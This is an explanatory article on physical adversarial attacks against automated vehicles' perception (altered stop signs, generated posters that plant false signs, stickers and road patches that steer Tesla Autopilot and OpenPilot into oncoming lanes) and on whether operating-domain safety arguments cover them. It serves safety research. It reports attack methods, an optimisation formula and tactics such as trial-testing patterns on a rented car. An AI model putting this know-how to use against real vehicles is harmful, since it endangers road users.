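# Deliberate physical manipulation of what vehicles perceive, and whether operating-domain assurance can cover it

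## How vehicles perceive their surroundings and how their safety is argued

Automated vehicles steer and brake based on sensor data about the road. An attacker can mislead them without breaking into their computers, because a sticker on a traffic sign, a painted line, a projected picture, a laser beam or a false radio signal can change the data before any software processes it. Aircraft are exposed to false radio signals too, because they also take their position from satellites. Researchers call this kind of interference a physical attack on perception. In *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, Chi, Msahli and colleagues define it by two features: the attacker changes the scene itself, whereas earlier research changed the pixels of a digital image, and the result depends on how the sensors and software respond together.

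Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), collected 48 peer-reviewed studies of such attacks on road vehicles, all from 2019 or later. In 41 of them, the attack altered the raw input to a sensor. Most of the 48 relied on simulation or recorded data, and only a minority included outdoor tests, so a high success rate in this literature often comes from attacking a model on a computer.

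### From camera image to brakes

As a car approaches a stop sign at 50 kilometres an hour, a camera behind the windscreen records perhaps thirty images a second and passes each one to a detector, a neural network trained on many labelled photographs. For each object it finds, the detector returns a rectangle marking where the object is, a label such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. The software drops detections that score below a set threshold.

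A single image rarely determines how the car responds to a sign. If the sign becomes legible at 80 metres and the car needs about 30 metres to stop comfortably, roughly a hundred images arrive before braking has to begin. A tracker combines detections from successive images into one object with one position, so the car doesn't lose the sign when the detector misses it in one image. Ordinary trackers hold an object for only a few seconds after the last detection. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested commercial sign-recognition systems and found that many store a detected sign's type and location until the car has passed it, however long that takes.

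The planner then uses the tracked sign, the car's position and the likely movements of other road users to calculate a speed that falls to zero at the stop line. The controller turns this plan into brake commands. As Khan and colleagues point out, each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so an early error carries through to every later stage. If the detector never reports the sign, the car will drive through the junction even if the planner and brakes work perfectly, unless a stored map or some other source supplies the missing sign.

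Other sensors provide what a camera measures badly. LiDAR measures precise distances and three-dimensional shapes by timing reflected laser light, though rain, snow and fog degrade it. Radar does the same with radio waves and also measures speed. It works in bad weather but resolves less detail. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, give the vehicle's absolute position, and onboard motion sensors keep that estimate updated when reception is lost.

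Sensor fusion combines data from the vehicle's sensors into one estimate. In one common design, the software projects each object the LiDAR has found into the camera image and checks whether it overlaps enough with an object the camera has found. A distance measurement helps check whether a pedestrian is really there, but it is little help in reading the lettering on a sign, where the vehicle depends mostly on its cameras.

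### The operating domain and the safety argument

According to Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, a developer must present an argument, supported by evidence, that the automated function is free from unreasonable risk in its intended context. The argument is limited to that context because no developer can show that a vehicle is safe everywhere. Engineers usually write the context down as an operational design domain (ODD), the road, speed, weather, light and traffic conditions for which they designed the system.

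Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) is a working example. Waymo runs driverless taxis, and in August 2026 it described its California domain as follows:

| Condition | What the domain included |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types that a taxi or delivery vehicle can reach, including freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain and fog; no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
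| Time | Day and night |
| Place | An area drawn on a map |

Waymo can narrow these limits from day to day. It designed the system to reach a "minimal risk condition" if a car meets conditions outside the current limits. This is a state that reduces the danger when a trip cannot continue, such as a stop at the roadside.

The following sections use "operating-domain assurance" to mean the argument that rests on such a description. The developer specifies the domain, samples situations from it, tests the system on that sample, releases the system if the results are good enough, and then monitors it in service. Some of the vocabulary comes from ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF concerns hazards that arise when a system works exactly as built but is not good enough for the situation. A triggering condition is the circumstance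 that exposes such a weakness. In the standard's example, an emergency-braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

A developer might define "good enough" by taking a tolerable accident rate from traffic statistics and setting a test target to match, such as a certain number of hours of driving with no hazardous behaviour. Meeting the target is evidence that the vehicle will achieve that rate only if the test driving resembles the driving that follows. Hours on dry roads in Arizona are weak evidence of safety in Boston in February, so Waymo repeats its validation before it starts driverless service in a new area.

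Monitoring exists because the sample always misses something. Draft United Nations rules would require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in operation, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use the lessons to update their hazard analysis, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved rules of this kind in June 2026.

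Waymo's freeway service is an example of the last step. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that it did so because the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Freeways had been part of the approved domain in August and were removed after experience in service. The method corrected a mistake here, but only after the cars had made it several times on public roads. Correction was easier because road works are common, the failures were obvious, and nobody had arranged the road works to confuse the cars.

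### Shift that happens and shift that someone chooses

A distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a system and the data it receives in service. Most shifts occur without anyone trying to cause them, as when fog comes in, lane paint wears away, mud covers a lens, or a city introduces a new sign design. Such changes can be dangerous, and a combination can be worse than any one alone. But fog occurs regardless of where a particular detector is weakest. Its frequency depends on the climate, so engineers can measure it, drive in fog, and estimate how often the system will fail in those conditions.

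An adversarially induced shift is one that someone creates on purpose to make the system fail, and it may be very small. For example, someone might stick a printed patch on a clean stop sign on a dry street at noon. The road type, speed, weather, hour and place all fall within the domain in the table above, which has no entry for the condition of signs. The car is therefore still within its stated limits and has no reason under that description to pull over.

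The patched sign lies inside the operating domain, but an attacker chose it deliberately, so it is not a random draw from that domain. Suppose that one in a billion of the patterns that would fit on a stop sign causes a certain detector to miss the sign. Ordinary stickers, dirt and graffiti will almost never produce such a pattern, so a test fleet could drive for decades without meeting one, and the developer could truthfully report that stickers on signs cause no measurable trouble. But an attacker with a copy of the detector can compute which changes lower its confidence, follow them to a pattern that works, and put that pattern on a sign. The one-in-a-billion figure is still correct for random patterns, but it does not predict how often cars will meet this one, which now depends on whether somebody wants to put it up.

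A second difficulty is that these failures are correlated. Accident statistics usually treat failures as roughly independent, but a patch stays on the sign after the first car has passed, and every later car with the same software has the same weakness. One person's decision can therefore cause a series of failures at one junction. An attacker can also respond to a repair by looking for a new patch when the old one stops working, whereas fog does not change when a developer retrains a detector on foggy images.

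Attackers face practical limits. A pattern that defeats a detector on a screen has to survive printing, imperfect placement, changing light and a viewing angle that shifts as the car moves. Chi and colleagues list all of these as reasons why attacks fail outdoors. The pattern must also avoid alarming people, or someone will remove it. A person can make only a limited set of changes to a street, and a developer can study them.

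The boundary between the two kinds of shift is not perfectly sharp either. People stick things on signs for reasons unrelated to cars, and a popular prank recurs at some rate, as potholes do. A fleet could encounter enough pranks for its developers to learn from them. That reasoning is weakest for a rare attack by a capable person, who may need it to work only once.

### The attacker

In the cases that follow, the attacker has access to the scene but not to the vehicle's software. Chi and colleagues assume an attacker who can place objects, paste paper or arrange lighting along a road, and who may be able to afford the same model of sensors as the target uses, or even the same model of car.

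What the attacker knows matters as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full design of the perception model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate the effect of any change in advance. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the system from outside. An attack with partial knowledge, such as the type of network but not its parameters, is called grey-box. Commercial systems are mostly closed, so the realistic route against them is usually a black-box transfer attack, in which the attacker develops the manipulation on a public model that does a similar job and hopes that it also works on the product. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks in the literature mostly concern cameras, while studies of LiDAR and radar tend to assume white-box knowledge. A white-box result establishes that a weakness exists, but not how easily an outsider could exploit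 it, which varies widely between cases.

The two main types of attack on camera systems are hiding attacks, which stop the system from reporting a sign or object that is there, and appearing attacks, which make it report one that is not. The sign memory that Wang and colleagues found in commercial cars stores a sign after a single detection. To hide a stop sign from such a car, an attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign, whereas an attack that plants a false sign has to succeed only once.

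As an invented example, suppose there are ten such moments, each independent of the others. A hiding attack that works 90 per cent of the time at each moment gets through all ten only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of ten). An appearing attack that works just 10 per cent of the time at each moment succeeds at least once in about 65 per cent of approaches. Real images of the same sign resemble one another, so the moments are not independent and the true figures would differ, but having more moments would still make hiding harder and appearing easier. It therefore matters whether an experiment achieved system-level success, meaning a change in what the whole vehicle does or displays, or only fooled a model on single images.

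Attackers may also have different aims. Research papers usually assume that the aim is a crash, which a hidden stop sign or a false lane line could cause. An attacker could instead use a false obstacle to stop the vehicle, whether to block a street, strand a passenger or have the car hit from behind. Others might try to divert the vehicle with false satellite signals. These aims put different demands on a defence, since a car that brakes whenever its sensors disagree is harder to drive into a wall but also easier for an attacker to stop.

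It is unclear whether a manipulated scene is just another operating condition. Developers already specify, sample and monitor for fog, glare and worn paint, and they could add tampered signs and false signals to the list. But ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, and a sample of ordinary driving does not include an opponent who chooses the conditions after seeing the system.

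## Stickers and posters on traffic signs

Traffic signs are an obvious target for an attacker who wants to control what a car perceives, because they stand unguarded in known places and cars read them mostly by camera. The attacker can put stickers on part of a sign or cover its whole face with a printed poster. Researchers have studied both methods since 2017, mostly by testing printed patterns on their own image-recognition models. When they tried the patterns on commercially available cars, most failed, but a few worked every time.

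### How a pattern misleads a model

An image classifier uses the pixels of a picture to calculate a score for each possible label, then returns the label with the highest score. Anyone with a copy of the classifier can calculate, for every pixel, whether a slightly lighter or darker shade would raise the score for "speed limit" and lower the score for "stop sign". Many small changes of this kind produce a picture that a person still reads as a stop sign but the classifier labels as a speed limit.

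A pattern computed from one photograph rarely survives on a street. Its effect may depend on fine differences between neighbouring pixels, which merge at a distance, stretch when the camera sees the sign from the side, and change colour in print or in evening light. The attacker therefore needs one pattern that works on average across many views. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wrote this as a search for the change δ that makes a certain sum as small as possible. Slightly simplified, the sum is:

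λ‖δ‖ + average over i of J( f( xᵢ + Tᵢ(δ) ), y* )

Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign from a different distance or angle, or in different light. Tᵢ scales and tilts the pattern to lie flat on the sign in that picture. The classifier is f, the false label the attacker wants is y*, and J is a penalty that grows as the classifier's output moves away from y*. The term λ‖δ‖ keeps the change small. The full version also confines the pattern to the sign, because an attacker cannot repaint the background, and penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

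In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured how much the averaging helps. They built 3D models of real scenes from photographs, attached a fixed patch to an object in each scene, and moved a virtual camera around it. A patch computed without averaging worked almost only in its original view. Averaging over changes of position and perspective considerably widened the region where the patch worked, while averaging over blur and image noise alone made little difference. Every patch still failed beyond some distance or angle.

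In 28 street scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, the region where the attack worked was lopsided, because a passing car sees a roadside sign from one side. The region also differed between the two detectors tested, so detectors that both miss a sign in one picture may begin to detect it at different points on the road.

Yuan and Zhang checked their method against printed patches on seven real objects, three of them road signs. At less than a metre and more than 45 degrees off centre, the printed patches fooled the classifier in 0.19 per cent of photographs. Pasting a warped patch into a picture, a common shortcut, had predicted about 60 per cent. Yuan and Zhang's own reconstruction was accurate at close range but overestimated the patches' success farther away, predicting 42 per cent beyond three metres and nearly head-on, where the real figure was 25 per cent. Cars need to read signs from tens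 of metres, so the street results are better evidence that patches work only over a limited distance than of what that distance is.

### The 2018 stop-sign experiment

Eykholt and colleagues released the best-known demonstration in 2017 and presented it at a computer vision conference in 2018. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), was a white-box attack on two sign classifiers they had trained themselves. The first classified 17 common American signs with 91 per cent accuracy. The second, trained on German signs with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, reached 95.7 per cent.

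For the stationary test, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees off centre. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labelled the altered sign as the intended speed limit sign and correctly classified a clean sign from the same position. For the moving test, they mounted a smartphone on a car, recorded video while driving towards the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame.

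| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success in video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with faint changes over the whole face | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti lettering | American | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees off centre, a sign with the black and white stickers scored 0.37 for "speed limit 45" and 0.31 for "stop". The researchers had also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they used a looser, partly random crop, the stickers produced the intended label in 70 per cent of cases on the American classifier and 60 per cent on the German one. The classifiers gave a wrong label, intended or not, in 90 and 100 per cent of cases respectively, which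 would be dangerous at a junction.

A car needs a detector that finds the sign in the whole scene, without anyone cropping the picture first. Whether the attack could fool such a detector became the main dispute about the experiment. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reached the conclusion in its title using data that the RP2 researchers had shared. Eykholt and colleagues answered that they had since fooled a detector with an improved version of the attack. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which recounts the exchange, adds that methods that work on digital images often fail on physical objects.

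The press was less cautious, although Fortune's *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars* (2017) did say below the headline that the demonstration had used no existing commercial driving or vision system. Studies still commonly score attacks on single images. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, reports success close to 80 per cent for a pattern around the edge of a sign. The test used photographs of A4 prints and a classifier known to the attacker.

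### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues tested the published attacks on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all with camera systems that recognise signs and display them to the driver. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they did not name the four, but they listed five models that include them: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave the researchers five functions to attack.

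Wang and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks that had already worked across different models in physical tests: RP2, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the original teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks with the original teams' advice. On the original test models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of their published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB did better than the original.

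The cars' software was closed, so these had to be black-box transfer attacks, with patterns computed on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions give 30 combinations.

They set up a stop sign or a 25 mph sign on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove each car towards it at 5 mph, starting from about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. They ran every combination three times. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

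| Car and function | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6, each in all three runs |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run, a success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer to unfamiliar models. The published rates also predicted poorly which attacks would work. FTE had the highest, 89.8 per cent, and had previously fooled one unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9 per cent, but produced one of the two successes.

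The 6.67 per cent is an average over cars and patterns, not the chance that a given car will miss an altered sign. Each combination of car and pattern gave the same result every time. Cars 1, 3 and 4 were never fooled, while Car 2 missed the stop sign on every approach when the sign carried either of two patterns. An attacker could rent that model, try a few patterns in an empty car park, and keep whichever worked. The full set of tests took the researchers little more than two hours per car. The attacker would have to experiment, though, because RP2 succeeded on Car 2 only when computed on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when computed on YOLO v5.

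Three runs per combination is a small sample. A pattern that worked on half of all approaches would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. But if many of the patterns had worked that often, some of the 30 combinations should have succeeded once or twice in three runs, and none did. Wang and colleagues considered making 30 runs of each combination, but that would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed during that time.

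Other limits matter more when applying the results to traffic. The study tested cars only in bright daylight and at one very low speed. It recorded what the car displayed, so it provides no evidence about braking. Because the cars are anonymised, nobody else can check whether Car 2's manufacturer has fixed the fault. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five brands on the list, although they tested only one model from each of four.

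The stickers are cheap, but most of the attacks on the four cars failed, and those tests covered only attempts to hide real signs. The researchers' university stressed the successes. UC Irvine (2025) announced that the project demonstrated the "low cost and ease" of sticker attacks and that sign-recognition systems could miss real signs or see nonexistent ones.

### Spatial memorisation

This is partly because many cars remember a sign until they have passed it, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. To test for this, they parked each car, held up a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there in every run, even after 60 seconds, but Car 1 did not.

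If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments during a vehicle's approach, the probability that it hides a real sign the whole time is pⁿ, and the probability that it makes the vehicle detect a false sign at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.9 and n = 10, these probabilities are about 35 per cent and nearly 100 per cent.

Real camera frames are correlated, however. If they were perfectly correlated, all ten moments would succeed or fail together, and both attacks would work 90 per cent of the time. The true success rate would therefore normally lie between 35 and 90 per cent for the hiding attack, and between 90 and 100 per cent for the appearing attack.

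The number of opportunities a car has to recognise a sign depends on its speed. Wang and colleagues estimate this number as d/(vt), where d is the distance from which the car can normally recognise the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time it needs to store a sign. If d is 50 metres and t is one second, a car travelling at 5 mph has about 22 opportunities, and a hiding attack that works 90 per cent of the time at each one would succeed on only about 10 per cent of approaches. At 30 mph the car has about four opportunities, and the attack would succeed on about 66 per cent of approaches. The slow driving on the parking roof may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road, although the calculation exaggerates the difference by assuming that the opportunities are independent.

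The researchers reprinted the three attacks to see how much the memory matters, and measured their success outdoors in five-metre bands from 0 to 30 metres. They then used the formula to estimate success over a whole approach at 25 to 35 mph. The test used a stop sign and an attacker who knew the model.

| Hiding attack | Average success per image | Success in the weakest band | Estimated success over the approach |
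|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

The RP2 attack hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but this was of little use because the detector usually recognised the sign at 5 to 10 metres. Attacks on six detectors that the attacker had not seen had an average success rate of 39.1 per cent when measured per image, but 12.6 per cent when measured over the vehicle's approach to the sign.

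Appearing attacks showed the opposite pattern. When the attacker knew the model, the appearing version of SIB worked about a third as often per image as the hiding version, but its estimated success over a whole approach was 87.6 per cent, against 45.1 per cent for hiding. On unfamiliar models, appearing succeeded 64.2 per cent of the time and hiding 12.4 per cent. A score on single frames can thus overstate or understate an attack's effect on a car, depending on the attacker's goal and how the car stores signs.

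A filter can defeat a hiding attack on a car with this memory by restoring the sign for just one moment, but a filter against false signs has to work every time. The memory's effect on an attack like the original RP2, which turned one sign into another, is harder to predict. If the car keeps its first reading, the outcome depends on what it reads farthest from the sign, but if later readings replace earlier ones, a speed limit depends on what it reads closest to the sign. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow.

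Memorisation cannot account for all 28 failures, because all six patterns also failed on Car 1, which had no such memory. Car 2 did have it and was the only car that any pattern fooled. Poor transfer from public models to the cars' own software is probably another large part of the explanation, but only the manufacturers can inspect that software to check.

### False signs, and whether the car reacts

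If a car stores a sign in memory after a single detection, appearing attacks should work better on commercial cars than hiding attacks did. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image generator to search for a picture that people take for street art or an advertisement but a detector classifies as a particular sign. An attacker can put such a picture on any visible surface, from a billboard to the back of a van, without touching a real sign.

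The researchers tested posters on two commercial cars from unnamed leading brands. The posters were meant to make the cars display a 5 km/h speed limit and, on one of the cars, a "children crossing" warning. The researchers drove past each poster ten times on a sunny afternoon, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the display in 97 per cent of runs. The pictures had been computed on a public model, so this too was a black-box transfer attack, but its success rate was far higher than the 6.67 per cent for hiding.

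The two figures are hard to compare because the cars, signs and methods all differed, and DiffSign is newer than the three attacks that Wang and colleagues rebuilt. In computer tests across eight detectors, DiffSign succeeded in 82.7 per cent of images and SIB's appearing version in 17.0 per cent, so better transfer explains some of the improvement. Two cars and two types of sign are also a small sample. Still, the difference is in the direction the memory formula predicts.

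The pictures were less good at escaping human attention. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people about one: 21 per cent thought that it contained a real stop sign, and only 41 per cent thought it likely to appear in daily life. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the word "STOP" from the description. Only 19 per cent of people then recognised a stop sign in the result, but the detector still found one in 82 per cent of cases. This suggests that people relied mostly on the word, and the detector more on shape and colour.

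Filters gave limited protection. NutNet, which looks for image regions unlike ordinary scenery, cut the attack's success rate to 44 per cent, but the detector then found only 4 per cent of genuine signs. Another filter, NAPGuard, preserved 97 per cent of genuine detections but let 83 per cent of the attacks through.

Like Wang and colleagues, Ma and colleagues recorded what the commercial cars displayed, not whether they braked. To study braking, they used a closed-loop simulation, in which the car's reaction changes what its camera sees next. The simulated car stopped for the DiffSign picture in all ten runs and never stopped for the older attacks designed to make a sign appear. The detector recognised the older patterns only at close range. One detection may be enough to display a sign on a dashboard, but these detections came too late for the car to respond. In a separate outdoor test,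 the detector recognised SIB's pattern from about 15 metres and DiffSign's from 30.

Other closed-loop tests show that an attack can fool a detector without changing how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70 per cent of detections to fail had no effect on a complete driving system. In *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), a simulated pedestrian wore a T-shirt with a flower pattern that a detector read as a stop sign. The detector's output shifted towards "stop sign", but the car did not stop in any of ten runs.

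The car stopped when the researchers placed the pattern on a signpost, so the pattern itself worked. It was too small on a T-shirt, and a larger version split between two pedestrians who stood still also failed every time. When the two walked alongside the slow-moving car and stayed in view, it stopped in up to half of the runs, so this driving software needed more than a brief detection to stop.

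Persistence also helped in *Beyond Crash* (2026), where the attacker drove ahead of the target in simulation and changed the patterns displayed on the back of the attacking vehicle as the target responded. The attack brought the target to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. This result is weak evidence about stickers on signs, which are in view for a few seconds and cannot adapt, but it suggests what an attacker gains by staying in front of the camera.

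Whether a brief false detection matters depends partly on how much evidence a car is designed to require before it accepts a sign. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding each time. If the car accepts a sign after one detection, an attack that hides a real sign works on about 0.1 per cent of approaches, and one that makes a false sign appear works on about 99.9 per cent. If the car requires three detections in a row, the figures become about 49 and 51 per cent. The stricter rule makes false signs much harder to plant but real ones much easier to hide, so a developer who adopts it in response to one kind of attack has to repeat the tests for the other.

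## Altered lane markings and road surfaces

A lane-keeping system detects the lines on the road many times a second while steering, whereas a car detects traffic signs only occasionally. Altering the road surface can therefore change where the car goes, while a false speed limit affects only how fast it travels. Researchers have tested this mainly on a Tesla with 2018 software and on OpenPilot, Comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, which owners can add to ordinary cars. A driver must supervise both systems, so the danger also depends on whether that person can correct the steering in time.

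### How detected lines become steering

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical system. A neural network finds points along the left and right lane lines in the camera image, and the software fits a smooth curve through each set. It averages the two curves to get the path to follow, so misplacing one line by a metre moves the path by half a metre. A controller then calculates the steering angle that keeps the car on this path.

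Normally, this loop corrects its own errors. If a gust pushes the car to the left, the lane's centre appears farther to the right in the next image, and the controller steers back. But if an altered road surface bends the detected lane to the left, the controller steers left to follow it. The next image then shows the road from farther left, and if the alteration still bends the detected lane from that position, the controller steers left again.

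A single wrong image does almost no harm, because the car limits how fast its steering can turn. In the system that Sato and colleagues tested, an error in one image could move the car at most 0.3 millimetres sideways at 45 mph (72 km/h). An attack has to succeed in image after image, but its effect then grows quickly. If the front wheels turn at a constant rate r, the sideways offset y after time t is roughly:

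y = v² r t³ / (6L)

Here v is the car's speed and L is the distance between its axles. Time is cubed because the steering angle grows steadily, the heading changes faster as that angle grows, and the offset depends on the heading. For a car with axles 2.7 metres apart, travelling at 20 metres per second while its wheels turn at 1.6 degrees per second, the offset is about 9 centimetres after half a second and 69 centimetres after one second. A driver would notice little in the first half-second, since cars often wander by that much.

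### The Keen Lab test

Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, published the first well-known attack on a commercial lane-keeping system. The lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Model S 75 running software version 2018.6.1. The researchers had broken into the car's driving computer and could study how it processed images, but the road attacks required no access to the target car.

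They first tried to hide a real lane line. Adding heavy interference to the camera image made the line disappear from the software's output, but weaker interference made almost no difference. Placing patches around a real line on the ground also made it disappear from the car's display, but even the smallest change that worked was so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice it. They concluded that inconspicuous markings were unlikely to disable lane recognition in a moving Tesla, and suspected that Tesla had trained the software on many broken and partly covered lines.

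This tolerance suggested the opposite attack, because software that recognises a line from a few worn fragments might also detect one from a few fragments that were never part of a line. The researchers added three tiny squares to a camera image, and the software detected a lane line with high confidence. They then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the real lines stopped. In Autosteer, the mode in which the car steers itself, the software treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on the car's right. The car followed them across the intersection towards the lane for oncoming traffic, where the software mistook the real line on the far side for the right-hand edge of the car's lane.

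Keen Lab concluded that the steering decision depended only on camera-based lane recognition. The car had other sensors, including radar, but nothing in the steering decision rejected a line that led into the oncoming lane. The lab argued that a car needs to recognise oncoming lanes on any road where traffic in both directions shares the surface. It demonstrated the attack but gave no success rate.

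### Objections to the test

A Tesla spokesperson called the attack unrealistic because a driver can override Autopilot at any time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*. Tesla had responded similarly when Keen Lab set off the car's automatic wipers with a picture on a television, saying that this was "not a real-world situation that drivers would face", Electrek reported. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, nevertheless publicly praised the lab's work, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* (2019).

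Others also questioned what the test proved about self-driving cars. The security company Sophos stressed that Autopilot was a driver-assistance feature, despite its name. Experts quoted in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* said that the test raised safety concerns but fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. That scope depends partly on how standards divide responsibility, but the stickers misled Autopilot regardless of how the test is classified.

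The researchers argued that the materials were easy to obtain and the attack was simple to carry out. The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground* added that drivers often come across strange markings in construction zones. Unlike a television in front of a windscreen, stray marks at a junction are not rare, so a car needs to handle them even if nobody attacks it.

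Sato and colleagues objected that lane-centring systems are meant for roads with lane lines, and Keen Lab had placed its stickers where there were none. When Sato and colleagues drew false lines on roads that already had real ones, the best arrangement diverted OpenPilot in only 2.5 per cent of cases, even though it extended over 12 metres and Keen Lab's stickers had covered less than 5. The Tesla result may therefore apply mainly to gaps in lane lines, though most junctions have such gaps.

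### Crafted markings on a real Tesla

Jing, Tang and colleagues, from Keen Lab and universities, later studied the same Tesla model and software version in more detail in *Too Good to Be Safe* (USENIX Security 2021). They treated the lane detector as a black box, feeding it altered camera images and recording the lines it produced. They used a search program to find markings that were hard for a person to see but produced a clear false line. The search succeeded in all five scenes they tried, which included clean and dirty ground, daylight and a dim garage.

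The researchers reproduced the markings on a real road with stickers. The detector found the false line at distances from 15 metres down to 3 metres, in both bright and dark conditions, though less clearly when the stickers lay at an angle to the direction of travel. At a crossroads, the car followed the false line 5.1 metres to the left at about 40 km/h and continued in the oncoming lane without anyone touching the controls. This is strong evidence of system-level success, since physical markings changed the path of a real commercial car. However, the paper describes only one such crossing and gives no success rate for repeated attempts.

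Jing and colleagues informed Tesla before publication. The company confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour in Autosteer, repeated that drivers must pay full attention, and did not mention any plan to fix the weakness. Both Tesla studies used software from 2018, so they are poor evidence about the company's current cars.

### Dirty road patches

Sato and colleagues designed a large printed road patch to attack a lane-centring system on roads with intact lines. The patch's pattern resembled dirt and was darker than the real lane lines, which remained visible, so a person would still see where the lane went. The researchers found no such patches among the listed limitations of the popular lane-centring systems they checked, so this attack, unlike the stickers at the Tesla junction, fell inside the stated operating domain.

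The patch changes the car's path, so the pattern has to work from positions the car reaches only if the attack is succeeding. The researchers predicted these positions with a model of the car's motion and generated the matching camera views while optimising the pattern. They compared this with the method used for stickers on signs, which averages over many possible views without predicting how the car will move. With 36-metre patches, their method succeeded in every case and the averaging method in half. With 12-metre patches, the rates were 66 per cent and zero.

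The main test used 40 ten-second recordings of real driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads. For each recording, the researchers ran one attack that tried to steer the car left and one that tried to steer it right, for 80 scenarios in total. The attacker knew the full design of OpenPilot's lane detector, version 0.7.0. An attack succeeded if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds, which meant moving 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road.

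| How visible the pattern was | Success rate | Average time to reach the lane edge |
|---|---|---|
| Least visible | 97.5% | 0.903 seconds |
| Intermediate | 100% | 0.887 seconds |
| Most visible | 100% | 0.886 seconds |

These results came from recorded images into which a computer had inserted the patch. Sato and colleagues tested the remaining steps separately:

- **Printing and camera:** They printed a road and patch at one-twelfth scale and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera. The software chose a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the predicted 23.4. Without the patch, it chose 0.9 degrees to the right.
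- **Collision in simulation:** The patch caused the car to hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions in each scenario.
- **A real car:** They installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and fed false lane-detection results directly into its software at about 28 mph (45 km/h). The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs. Without the false results, it missed them in all ten.

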